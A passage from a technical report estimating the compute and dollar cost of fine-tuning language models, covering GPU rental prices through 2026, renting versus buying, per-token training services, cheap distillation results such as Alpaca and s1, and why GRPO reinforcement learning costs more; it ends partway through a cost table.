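In *FinLoRA*, Wang, Patel and colleagues (2025) reported the time and cost of a job very close to this one. They trained LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama on financial tasks, such as judging the mood of news headlines and finding figures in company accounts. With the fixed weights stored in 8 bits, training took 14.9 hours on four A5000 workstation cards. That is 59.6 GPU-hours, which cost $15.50 at an estimated $0.26 per GPU-hour.

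The training data comes to about 128 million tokens, estimated by multiplying each dataset's number of training examples by its average prompt length and assuming that the lengths are in tokens. About four fifths of the tokens come from long extracts of company filings. One pass through this data with LoRA takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. An A5000 has a peak speed of about 111 trillion FLOP a second, so 59.6 GPU-hours at full speed would provide 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

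If training went through the data once, the cards ran at about 17% of their peak speed, matching the one sixth that Khandelwal and colleagues found. Two passes would mean 34%, and four would mean 69%, which is hard to believe for workstation cards. The formula is therefore about right, but assuming 40% utilisation and a single pass would have predicted 26 GPU-hours for a run that took 60. Doubling the estimate before booking machines seems wise.

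Storing the fixed weights in 4 bits did not slow training down. The QLoRA run took 14.1 hours, slightly less than the 8-bit run, although the QLoRA adapter also had half the rank.

### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The cost of a run depends on when it takes place, because GPU rents fell for two years and then rose sharply. The longest public series of GPU rental prices comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry and also helps AI companies find GPUs to rent. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an average of H100 prices across the market that gives more weight to the large cloud companies. This average fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $3.91 by the end of 2024 and $2.79 in July 2025.

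One-year contracts were much cheaper throughout. They cost around $3 an hour in 2023 and reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025. A month later, a16z's *Charts of the Week* reported that H100 and A100 rents had stabilised after dropping in the spring and summer. Most people in the market had expected rents to fall further as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived.

Instead, the one-year price rose almost 40%, to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes this mainly to demand from coding agents, image and video generation, and companies running open-weight models. Supply also tightened as memory chips became much more expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies postponed new installations. On-demand H100s cost between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour in January and were sold out from February to April.

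Short-term prices then rose too. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that H100 rents had risen 63% in one month, using data from Ornn, a start-up that tracks GPU prices and finds capacity for other start-ups. In July, Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* put spot prices more than 40% above their February low. The two figures are hard to reconcile exactly, which is common with GPU prices.

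List prices rose in the autumn. Nebius, an AI cloud company, raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October 2026, according to a customer notice that Asianet Newsable reported. Its price for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, rose from $4.50 to $5.40, and its price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from $7.15 to $8.50. Westenberg adds in the blog post *Is Compute the New Oil?* that Amazon's price for H100 time reserved in advance rose from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, and that two smaller providers, Lambda and Runpod, also raised their prices.

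The rise in H100 rents over the full year is less certain, because two press reports of an October a16z analysis of Ornn's data disagree. Asianet Newsable reported that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200. It separately reported that rents were 9% to 143% above a depreciation line, which assumes that a GPU loses its value evenly over six years. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, listed rises since January of 9% for the A100, 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200.

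The Russian article's lowest and highest figures match the ends of the depreciation gap, so it probably confused the two measures. The H100 figures support this. By late October a six-year depreciation line would have fallen by about 14%, so a rent 35% above its January level would be about 56% above the line, close to the article's 54%. The H200 figures don't fit, because a rent that had risen 160% should be more than 143% above a falling line. The 35% is the better figure for the H100, though it deserves some caution. a16z also has an interest in Ornn's success. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that a16z's crypto fund led Ornn's $33 million seed round in June.

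### Why quotes for the same chip differ

In November 2026, the median on-demand price of an H100 was $3.92 an hour, according to the research firm AIMultiple. On Lium, a marketplace for GPU time, the median was $1.79. Amazon's reserved price in October was more than three times Lium's median. These prices are for the same chip, but the terms differ.

Spot capacity is usually the cheapest short-term option, but the provider can take it back at short notice. On-demand customers keep the machine for as long as they pay and can stop at any time. The provider charges more for this because it bears the risk that the machine will sit idle. In a one-year contract, the customer takes on that risk, often paying about 25% in advance, and gets a lower hourly price in return. AI companies sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of GPUs.

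Contract prices also react sooner than on-demand prices. As SemiAnalysis explains, an on-demand provider keeps its price fixed for months while the share of its machines in use rises and falls, and raises the price only when nearly all of them are taken. A list price can therefore stay steady during a shortage, even when there is nothing to rent. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the one-year contract price rose almost 40%, while the composite average stayed between $2.80 and $2.84.

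The rental price of a GPU also depends on the provider and the type of cluster. Large cloud companies tend to charge more than marketplaces, where the machine may belong to a small operator with slow storage and little support. Patel estimates that AI companies pay about twice the spot price for large, secure clusters. He cites a deal in which Google reportedly rents 110,000 Blackwell GPUs from SpaceX for $900 million a month, or about $11 per GPU-hour.

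These differences are an obstacle for financial exchanges that want to sell futures on GPU rents. The US futures regulator has asked for public comment, and according to Newcomer the main question is whether computing power is standardised enough to trade.

Cheaper GPU rentals are often good enough for fine-tuning. A run of a few hours on one to eight GPUs needs no fast network between servers, and if it saves its progress regularly, an interruption loses only minutes of work. Confidential data, such as patient records, may rule out using a marketplace. One-year contracts make sense only for people who use the machine most of the time, because eight H100s at $2.35 an hour each cost about $165,000 a year whether or not anyone uses them.

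### What the standard job costs

The next table shows what the 100-million-token job costs with LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter model. The Nebius and Amazon prices are from October 2026, and the others are from November.

| GPU and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | Cost at 40% of peak | Cost at one sixth of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, median on the Lium marketplace | $1.79 | $4 | $10 |
| H100, median on-demand | $3.92 | $9 | $21 |
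| H100, Nebius on-demand | $4.50 | $10 | $24 |
| H100, Amazon, reserved in advance | $5.97 | $13 | $32 |
| A100, median on-demand | $1.94 | $14 | $33 |
| RTX 4090 gaming card, median | $0.48 | $6 | $16 |

The A100 costs half as much per hour as the H100 but more per job, because it is about a third as fast. The gaming card is cheaper than either at the median price, but its 24 GB of memory limits it to small models and short texts. The LoRA job would take at least 13 hours on this card.

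Full fine-tuning of the same model costs $13 to $32 at the median H100 price. For a 70-billion-parameter model, LoRA costs $77 to $185 and full fine-tuning $116 to $278. The $278 figure could more than triple if the two servers communicate slowly.

The rent increases of 2026 therefore make little difference to a single run. Nebius's October increase added about $2 to the cost of full fine-tuning for the 8-billion-parameter model. The increases matter more to a group that rents all its GPU time. A week with four H100s cost about $2,600 at November's median price, and a week with four A100s cost about $1,300. These prices cover one run that works the first time, but projects also pay for failed runs and for people.

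### Renting or buying

Buying a GPU pays off once its owner has used it for enough hours that renting would have cost more:

break-even hours = purchase cost ÷ (hourly rent − hourly running cost)

Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, a newsletter article with figures from 2024, puts the cost of installing and maintaining an H100 in a data centre at $50,000 or more, excluding electricity and cooling. If electricity and cooling add about $0.20 an hour, buying an H100 breaks even with renting one at November 2026's median price of $3.92 an hour after about 13,400 hours. That is a year and a half of continuous use, or 31% of the hours in five years.

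How much use a GPU must get to justify buying it depends heavily on the rental price. The owner would have to keep it busy for 72% of the five years to match Lium's rent of $1.79 an hour, but only 20% to match Amazon's $5.97. Rising rental prices have made buying more attractive, at least for anyone who bought before the rises. An H100 would take 3.8 years of continuous use to pay for itself at the one-year contract price of October 2025, and 2.7 years at the March 2026 price.

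A single research group rarely uses enough GPU-hours to make buying cheaper than renting. Four H100s would cost $200,000 and break even after about 54,000 GPU-hours, or eighty weeks at 672 GPU-hours a week. Over five years, that means sixteen weeks of full use a year, far more than a typical project needs. A department that shares the four GPUs among several groups could reach that easily. The queues that researchers complain about keep university clusters busy, which is part of why the clusters are cheap.

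The purchase price is the least reliable figure in this calculation. Server makers raised their prices in early 2026, and Barkr, which tracks sales of used GPUs, reports that resale prices rose 18% between July 2024 and March 2026. If an H100 now costs $60,000 to install, it has to be in use for 37% of the five years instead of 31%. Higher resale prices also let the owner recover more of the money at the end.

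The useful life of a GPU is also uncertain. An H100 that became obsolete after three years would have to be busy about half the time to break even, but recent evidence suggests that GPUs stay useful for longer. The cloud company CoreWeave has signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029, nine years after that chip appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. When a contract for a batch of H100s expired, the company immediately rebooked them at 95% of the original price. But CoreWeave profits when people believe that old chips keep their value, and these deals were made during a shortage, which makes them weak evidence of how long chips normally stay useful.

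### Paying by the token

Some companies sell training as a service. The customer uploads data and pays for each token processed, and the company manages the GPUs. Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, does this for open-weight models using LoRA. It began with a waiting list, but anyone can now sign up (Thinking Machines, *Tinker*).

In November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* listed Tinker's price per million training tokens as $0.44 for Qwen3-8B, $1.463 for the newer Qwen3.5-9B and $4.103 for Qwen3.8-27B. At these prices, the standard job would cost $44, $146 and $410. Training the 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA on an H100 rented at the median price costs $9 to $21, so Tinker charges two to five times as much. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, similarly estimates two to four times for small models, though he writes for a company that sells cloud computing. For the 27-billion-parameter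 model, Tinker charges about six to fourteen times as much as renting would cost.

The comparison somewhat understates the cost of renting, because a rented GPU costs money while its user installs software and looks for bugs. Tinker's $44 would pay for about 11 hours on an H100 at the median price, and the run takes about two of those hours at 40% utilisation. A student who expects to spend the other nine getting the program to work would save nothing by renting, but someone who runs the same program fifty times would save a lot.

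Tinker is most useful for models that are too big for a university's machines. Kimi-K2.6, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, needs about 2 TB for its weights at 2 bytes each, more than 25 H100s can hold. The standard job on it would cost $484. Mixture-of-experts models cost less than dense models of similar size because Tinker charges based on the number of parameters used per token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, has less than a third of the price of the dense 27-billion-parameter model.

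Prices per token need not follow GPU rents. Huynh reported that Tinker's price for Qwen3-8B would rise from $0.40 to $0.44 in July 2026, a 10% increase in a year when rents rose much more. The price of using finished models fell. In late November the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, in *AI* (2026), relayed an Axios report that token prices had dropped sharply since the summer, while the H100 rental index had risen over the year. It attributed the drop to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

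The main drawback of a service is that the customer depends on the company to keep offering it. In June 2026, Tinker retired Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-32B and many other models, and by November it had no dense model larger than 27 billion parameters. A group that had published results with a retired model could no longer repeat the experiment on Tinker, although it could still download the original weights and train on other machines.

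Customers of closed models do not have that option. OpenAI is shutting down the service that lets customers fine-tune its models themselves. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026. From 2 July, only those that had run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could start new training jobs. Nobody will be able to start one after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

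Fine-tuning through a commercial service can cost much more than training on local hardware. Wang and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on their financial tasks would cost $312 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices. Fine-tuning Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite through Google's service cost $162, and fine-tuning Llama on their own four workstation cards cost $15.50. Llama with LoRA also had the higher average score, 74.7 against 71.1 for the fine-tuned Gemini, although Gemini did better on the general financial tasks.

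## How capable are models fine-tuned cheaply on examples?

Since 2023, several groups have reported that a day or less of supervised fine-tuning brought an open-weight model close to a leading commercial one in performance. Most of them used distillation, which means they took their training examples from a stronger model, called the teacher.

The first of the well-known models fine-tuned cheaply on examples was Stanford University's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released in March 2023. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), from a team at Berkeley and four other universities, followed about two weeks later. In May, Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to train their chatbot Guanaco. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried the approach on competition mathematics in *s1* (2025).

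| Model | Base model | Training examples | GPU time | Stated cost | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 52,000 from OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | 3 hours on eight A100s | Under $100, plus under $500 for the examples | 90 wins and 89 losses against its teacher |
| Vicuna | LLaMA, 13 billion | About 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT | One day on eight A100s | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's score |
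| Guanaco | LLaMA, 65 billion | About 9,000 from people, with no teacher | 24 hours on one 48 GB card | None | 99.3% of ChatGPT's score |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 from Google's Gemini | 26 minutes on 16 H100s | None | 57% on a mathematics contest, up from 27% |

ChatGPT here means the spring 2023 version. At median GPU rental prices in November 2026, the Alpaca run would cost about $47 and the s1 run about $27. LMSYS kept Vicuna's cost to $300 by using spot machines, and estimated that it would have been about $1,000 without them. Meta had used 135,000 GPU-hours to pretrain the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, about 700 times as many as the Vicuna run took.

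### The chatbots of 2023

Taori and colleagues at Stanford began work on Alpaca just after Meta released LLaMA, a capable foundation model. To make training examples, they started with 175 human-written instructions and answers, showed samples of them to text-davinci-003, and had it generate thousands more in the same style.

Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers to requests such as writing emails and social media posts with the teacher's, without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so Alpaca could have been somewhat better or worse than its teacher. A bigger problem is that such requests test writing more than knowledge. Asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca answered Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

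LMSYS had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, read two chatbots' answers to the same question and score each out of ten. Over 80 questions, Vicuna got 638 points and ChatGPT got 693, which gives the 92%. But untuned LLaMA, a poor chatbot, averaged 6.4 out of ten, and its 513 points were 74% of ChatGPT's total. Vicuna's total also varied with its opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about code and mathematics.

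Guanaco's 99.3% comes from the same 80 questions, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. Dettmers and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first, so they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. Guanaco was trained on crowd-sourced conversations whose rules forbade contributors from using GPT models, so its examples came from people rather than another model. At 13 billion parameters, Guanaco scored 90.4% and Vicuna 94.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Guanaco's 9,000 human-written conversations may therefore have been about as useful as Vicuna's 70,000 from ChatGPT.

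The exam results were much less impressive. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 63.4% before this fine-tuning and 62.2% after. When Dettmers and colleagues trained the same model on a large collection of standard language tasks instead, it reached 63.9% on MMLU but only 48.4% of ChatGPT's score as a chatbot.

Human raters' preferences were also only weakly related to exam scores. The raters ranked the 7-billion-parameter Guanaco above ChatGPT and level with the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco, although the smaller Guanaco scored 36.6% on MMLU and the larger one 57.0%. Random guessing scores about 25%.

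### Why human raters were impressed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated this mismatch in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The researchers also evaluated the models on tests with definite right answers: MMLU, the HumanEval programming problems, and Natural Questions, which covers facts found in Wikipedia.

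Crowd workers judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. On tests, though, the models fine-tuned on ChatGPT output did no better than untuned ones, and sometimes did worse. Training on more of that output didn't help, but using a larger base model did.

This happened because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost the same as the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 described as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

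Crowd workers who lacked the expertise or time to check answers easily mistook confident, well-organised ones for correct ones. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong. The researchers left coding questions out of the human evaluation because crowd workers could not judge them reliably, so the raters never saw one area where the imitation models were weak.

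Training for one specific task worked much better than training on general conversations. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT generated to resemble those in the Natural Questions test. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% on that test without fine-tuning, 15% after training on general conversations, and 27% after training on these questions. ChatGPT scored 31%, so the task-specific training closed almost two thirds of the original gap.

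Some of that improvement probably came from learning the right format. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, which is usually a few words long. A model trained on chat may reply in a full sentence and get no credit for a fact it knows. This could also explain the drop to 15%. The 6,000 generated questions are unlikely to have covered most of the facts in the test, so the fine-tuned model was presumably making better use of what LLaMA had learned in pretraining.

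Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and advised open-source developers to build better base models instead of imitating commercial ones. Their experiments cover only simple supervised fine-tuning of fairly weak models. Some of the test questions may also have been in ChatGPT's training data, which would exaggerate its lead.

### s1: from 59,000 questions to 1,000

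Muennighoff and colleagues started from a much better model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Alibaba had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and it could solve 84% of a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. They wanted to turn it into a reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 had made such models popular in 2024, but OpenAI had not published the method.

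They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from one large collection of mathematics problems. Others came from science olympiads, law school admission tests, Stanford's doctoral exams in probability, and brain-teasers from interviews for trading jobs. For every question, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Google's reasoning model, generate a worked solution. They then reduced the collection in stages:

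- Removing questions for which Google's service had returned an error left 54,116.
- Removing badly formatted questions, such as those that referred to missing images, left 51,581.
- Removing questions that Qwen models with 7 or 32 billion parameters could already solve left 24,496.
- To make the final selection, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and then a question from that area, favouring those with long solutions. They stopped at 1,000 questions from 50 areas.

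They exempted 384 of the final 1,000 examples from the later filters because they already trusted the sources. They also kept solutions with wrong answers because they wanted the model to learn how to work through a problem. By their automatic grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions were correct.

Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. That is little compute even by academic standards, but a group with four 80 GB cards would not have enough memory for full fine-tuning and would have to use LoRA.

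The next table compares the fine-tuned model with the unmodified Qwen model and two others. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem contest for strong American high school students, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | 500 competition problems | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, unmodified | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
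| s1 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with forced longer reasoning | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the AIME score from 8 problems solved to 15. s1 then beat o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics but remained far behind it in science. The Chinese company DeepSeek did better with a model of the same size by training it on 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. The extra 799,000 examples added about 16 points on AIME and much less on the other two tests.

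The choice of questions mattered. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 GPU-hours and gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than s1 without forced reasoning. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen questions scored only 36.7%, and one trained on 1,000 questions chosen for variety but not difficulty scored 26.7%, the same as the unmodified model.

### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model outputs a marker when it finishes reasoning, and then gives its answer. Muennighoff and colleagues wrote software that can insert the marker early to cut the reasoning short, or block the marker and add the word "Wait", after which the model often checks its work. In their example, s1 counted two r's in "raspberry", continued after a "Wait", and corrected the answer to three.

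Adding "Wait" four times raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. The gains had levelled off by the sixth time, partly because the model tended to fall into loops. Adding "Wait" made almost no difference on the 500 competition problems. The researchers also shortened and lengthened the model's reasoning, and found that accuracy rose steadily with the amount of reasoning. They presented this as the first open reproduction of the pattern OpenAI had shown for o1.

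In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (July 2025), Wu argued that most of this curve came from cutting the working short. Wu imposed length limits on three other models, including two Qwen models that had never trained on long worked solutions, and found the same shape as for s1. Any model does worse if it has to answer before it has finished, and some problems take longer than others, so accuracy falls gradually as the limit gets tighter. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model can learn to reason for longer and so solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

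Adding "Wait" did not reliably improve accuracy in Wu's tests. The score of s1 rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, because the model kept switching its answer to the same problem. In four other models, two additions raised average accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same after each addition. The models often wrote that they would check their work and then repeated it. A user who does not know the right answer also cannot tell when to stop adding "Wait".

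This criticism of the forced reasoning is convincing, but it doesn't undermine the main result. Without forcing, s1 still scored 50.0% on AIME, far above the unmodified model's 26.7%. Wu's figures make the improvement look larger, because they put the unmodified model at 13.3%. Wu used a different prompt and averaged three runs with some randomness, while Muennighoff and colleagues normally ran each model once without randomness.

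AIME scores vary a lot between evaluations. DeepSeek's distilled model scores 72.6% in one comparison in the s1 paper, 58.3% in another, and 77.8% in Wu's tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of two or three problems between models means very little.

### The same method in medicine

*m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the s1 method to medical questions, where reasoning is less useful without the relevant facts. The researchers began with about 196,000 exam and research questions and removed those that either of two Qwen models could answer, which left 37,000. They used R1 to generate solutions and this time kept only the 23,000 with correct answers. From these they selected 1,000 to cover a wide range of medical subjects.

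Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these 1,000 examples raised its average score on ten sets of medical questions from 60.7% to 68.2%. The best specialised medical models in the comparison had more than twice as many parameters and scored 70% and 71%. Their developers had used 40,000 problems and reinforcement learning.

Longer reasoning helped up to about 4,000 tokens, after which accuracy could fall. Adding "Wait" to make the model keep reasoning helped little and sometimes turned right answers into wrong ones. Huang and colleagues found that the main obstacle was missing medical knowledge. A model that had a fact wrong would reconsider a correct answer and reason its way to an incorrect one.

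Adding examples also helped more than it had in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 51.3% to 57.8% with 1,000 examples and to 60.3% with 23,000, which is about what the 32-billion-parameter model scored without fine-tuning.

### Where the ability comes from

When cheap fine-tuning produces a capable model, there are three possible explanations. The base model may already have had the ability but seldom used it, the teacher model may have supplied it through the examples, or the training may have created an ability that neither model had. The explanation determines whether anyone planning a project should look for a better base model, a better teacher or a better training method.

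To find out what the base model can already do, researchers can let it attempt each problem many times and check whether any solution is correct. In a similar test, Muennighoff and colleagues ran the unmodified Qwen model 64 times per problem and took the most common answer, but this still did not match s1's accuracy. However, a model that solves a problem in 5 of 64 attempts has some ability to solve it, even though the correct answer would probably not be the most common one. Counting the problems with at least one correct solution would be more informative, though on a contest with whole-number answers, someone would also have to check the working for lucky guesses.

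When Huang and colleagues prompted the base 32-billion-parameter model to reason step by step, its average medical score rose by only 0.3 points, compared with 7.6 points from fine-tuning. A simple instruction was not enough to bring out whatever the model already knew.

In two comparisons, the base model mostly determined how good the fine-tuned model could be. Training on the same 1,000 medical examples improved the 7-billion-parameter model by 6.5 points and the 32-billion-parameter model by 7.6, so the larger model stayed about ten points ahead. Gudibande and colleagues found that a bigger base model raised test scores but more imitation data did not.

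The choice of teacher, the model that writes the training solutions, mattered a great deal for s1's performance on hard problems. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the base model and the 1,000 questions the same, replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's, and trained again. The score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. On AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the release of s1, it rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Solutions from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 gave worse results than R1's.

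For the chatbots of 2023, the evidence favours the first explanation, that LLaMA already had the knowledge and fine-tuning taught it to answer in a helpful style. Guanaco shows that the examples did not have to come from a stronger model, and its flat MMLU score suggests it learned few new facts from them. The targeted training on Natural Questions probably worked much the same way, though ChatGPT may have supplied some facts.

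The s1 result seems to combine the first two explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned to reason during pretraining and that their 1,000 examples only activated the ability. So few examples, nearly half of them with wrong answers, are unlikely to have taught it much mathematics. But if any long solutions could activate the ability, the 1,000 questions chosen only for variety should have worked too, and changing the teacher should have made little difference. Qwen had probably already learned the mathematics, and the teacher's solutions trained it to keep working on hard problems. The medical results also fit this explanation, though some of the extra gain from 23,000 examples may come from facts that the smaller model learned from R1.

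None of these cases is good evidence that training created a new ability. Showing that would require problems that the fine-tuned model can solve but its teacher and base model cannot, even with many attempts. On AIME 2024, s1 scored 56.7% at best and its teacher Gemini scored 60.0%. The version of s1 trained on R1's solutions also scored 56.7%, while R1 scored 79.8%. A model that learns by copying solutions is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. Reinforcement learning has no such limit in principle, because the model learns from its own attempts, but researchers disagree about whether it adds new abilities in practice.

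## Why does reinforcement learning cost more?

Supervised fine-tuning starts with a finished set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during the run, and it has to keep generating more because old attempts become less useful for training as the model changes. For a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens per attempt, generating this data takes most of the GPU time.

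### One training step

Recent work on reasoning mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, or a close variant of it. One training step works like this:

1. The software picks a batch of problems with known answers. The model writes a group of attempts at each problem, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a score of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
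3. The software turns each score into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than the rest of its group.
4. The update makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage gives a stronger push, and a cap discourages big changes in a single step.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, give the formula for the advantage:

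advantage = (attempt's score − group's mean score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been about 2.65, so rare successes get more weight. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so rewarding a correct solution that includes a pointless detour also reinforces the detour.

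Dividing by the standard deviation seems to matter little. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with and without it.

If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the GPU time used on those attempts doesn't improve the model. Khatri and colleagues therefore drop such groups from the update, and they stop using a problem once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

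A weak model faces the opposite difficulty. Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, trained a model with 135 million parameters from scratch on one GPU and then tried reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 24 of 1,319 test problems. If all problems were equally hard, about 86% of groups of eight attempts would contain no correct answer. After reinforcement learning it solved 21, and in a second run with longer attempts it solved 16. Li ran each version only once, so these drops could be chance, and the training settings may also have caused them. But the lack of improvement is what one would expect from the formula.

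### Where the GPU time goes

In many of their experiments, Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts per step. If each attempt has 10,000 tokens, thirteen steps produce about as many tokens as the 100-million-token job priced earlier. Reinforcement learning usually takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes text that it then trains on, and the writing takes longer than the training. A GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once during training. But each new token depends on the ones before it, so to write text the GPU has to run the model again for every token, and it spends much of that time reading weights from memory. Writing a token takes only two operations per parameter, compared with six for training on it, but uses the GPU's arithmetic capacity far less efficiently.

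*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the effect on Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Attempts by the reasoning versions, called Olmo 3 Think, averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and some reached the limit of 32,768. For the 32-billion-parameter version, one set of GPUs used 68,500 H100-hours to generate attempts, and another used 27,400 for training. The training GPUs sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for attempts.

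The six-operation rule predicts that training on the 18.7 billion tokens in this run would take about 2,500 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The run took 95,900 in total, 38 times as many. The rule predicts the GPU time for supervised fine-tuning to within a factor of about two, but it is no use for reinforcement learning unless it also accounts for the time spent generating responses and waiting.

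Much of the waiting happens because attempts differ in length. A few very long ones can hold up a batch, and extra GPUs cannot make a single attempt finish much sooner. Software can reduce the waste. Morrison and colleagues started a new attempt as soon as an old one finished, which they estimate avoided a 54% loss. Khatri and colleagues sent updated weights mid-attempt to the GPUs writing the attempts, so neither they nor the training GPUs had to stop. Their method reached about the same final performance with less computation.

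Attempts can also get longer as training goes on. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a stage in which a 7-billion-parameter model's average attempt grew from about 4,000 to 6,500 tokens within 500 steps, while its AIME 2024 score rose from 55% to 62%. A group that times the first few steps and multiplies by the total number of steps will underestimate the cost of such a run.

The idle GPUs use less electricity than the busy ones. In the Olmo 3 runs, a GPU drew about 600 watts when generating attempts and 130 to 220 watts when assigned to training, so generation accounted for 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model. That post-training used about 98,000 kWh, including the rest of the data centre's equipment and cooling. The equivalent stages for the ordinary instruction-following version used about 5,700 kWh, about a seventeenth as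 much, mostly because its attempts were shorter and its training took fewer steps.

LoRA reduces the memory needed for reinforcement learning, as it does for other fine-tuning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 120-billion-parameter model with rank-32 adapters. But a model with an adapter still has to generate every attempt in full, so LoRA does little to reduce the main cost.

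### What runs have cost

Akgül and colleagues collected the costs of several open projects that used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. Some of the GPU-hour figures come from the projects' own reports and others are estimates. The table adds the two Olmo 3 Think runs and gives each figure as a multiple of the academic yardstick of 672 GPU-hours, or four GPUs for a week. Dollar costs mostly use rental prices from April 2026.

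| Project | Model size | GPU-hours | Basis | Cost | Weeks on four such GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 1.5 billion | 96 (A40) | Reported | $42 | 0.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 7 billion | 240 (H100) | Reported | $600 | 0.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 4 billion | 1,536 (H100) | Reported, rounded to days | $4,600 | 2.3 |
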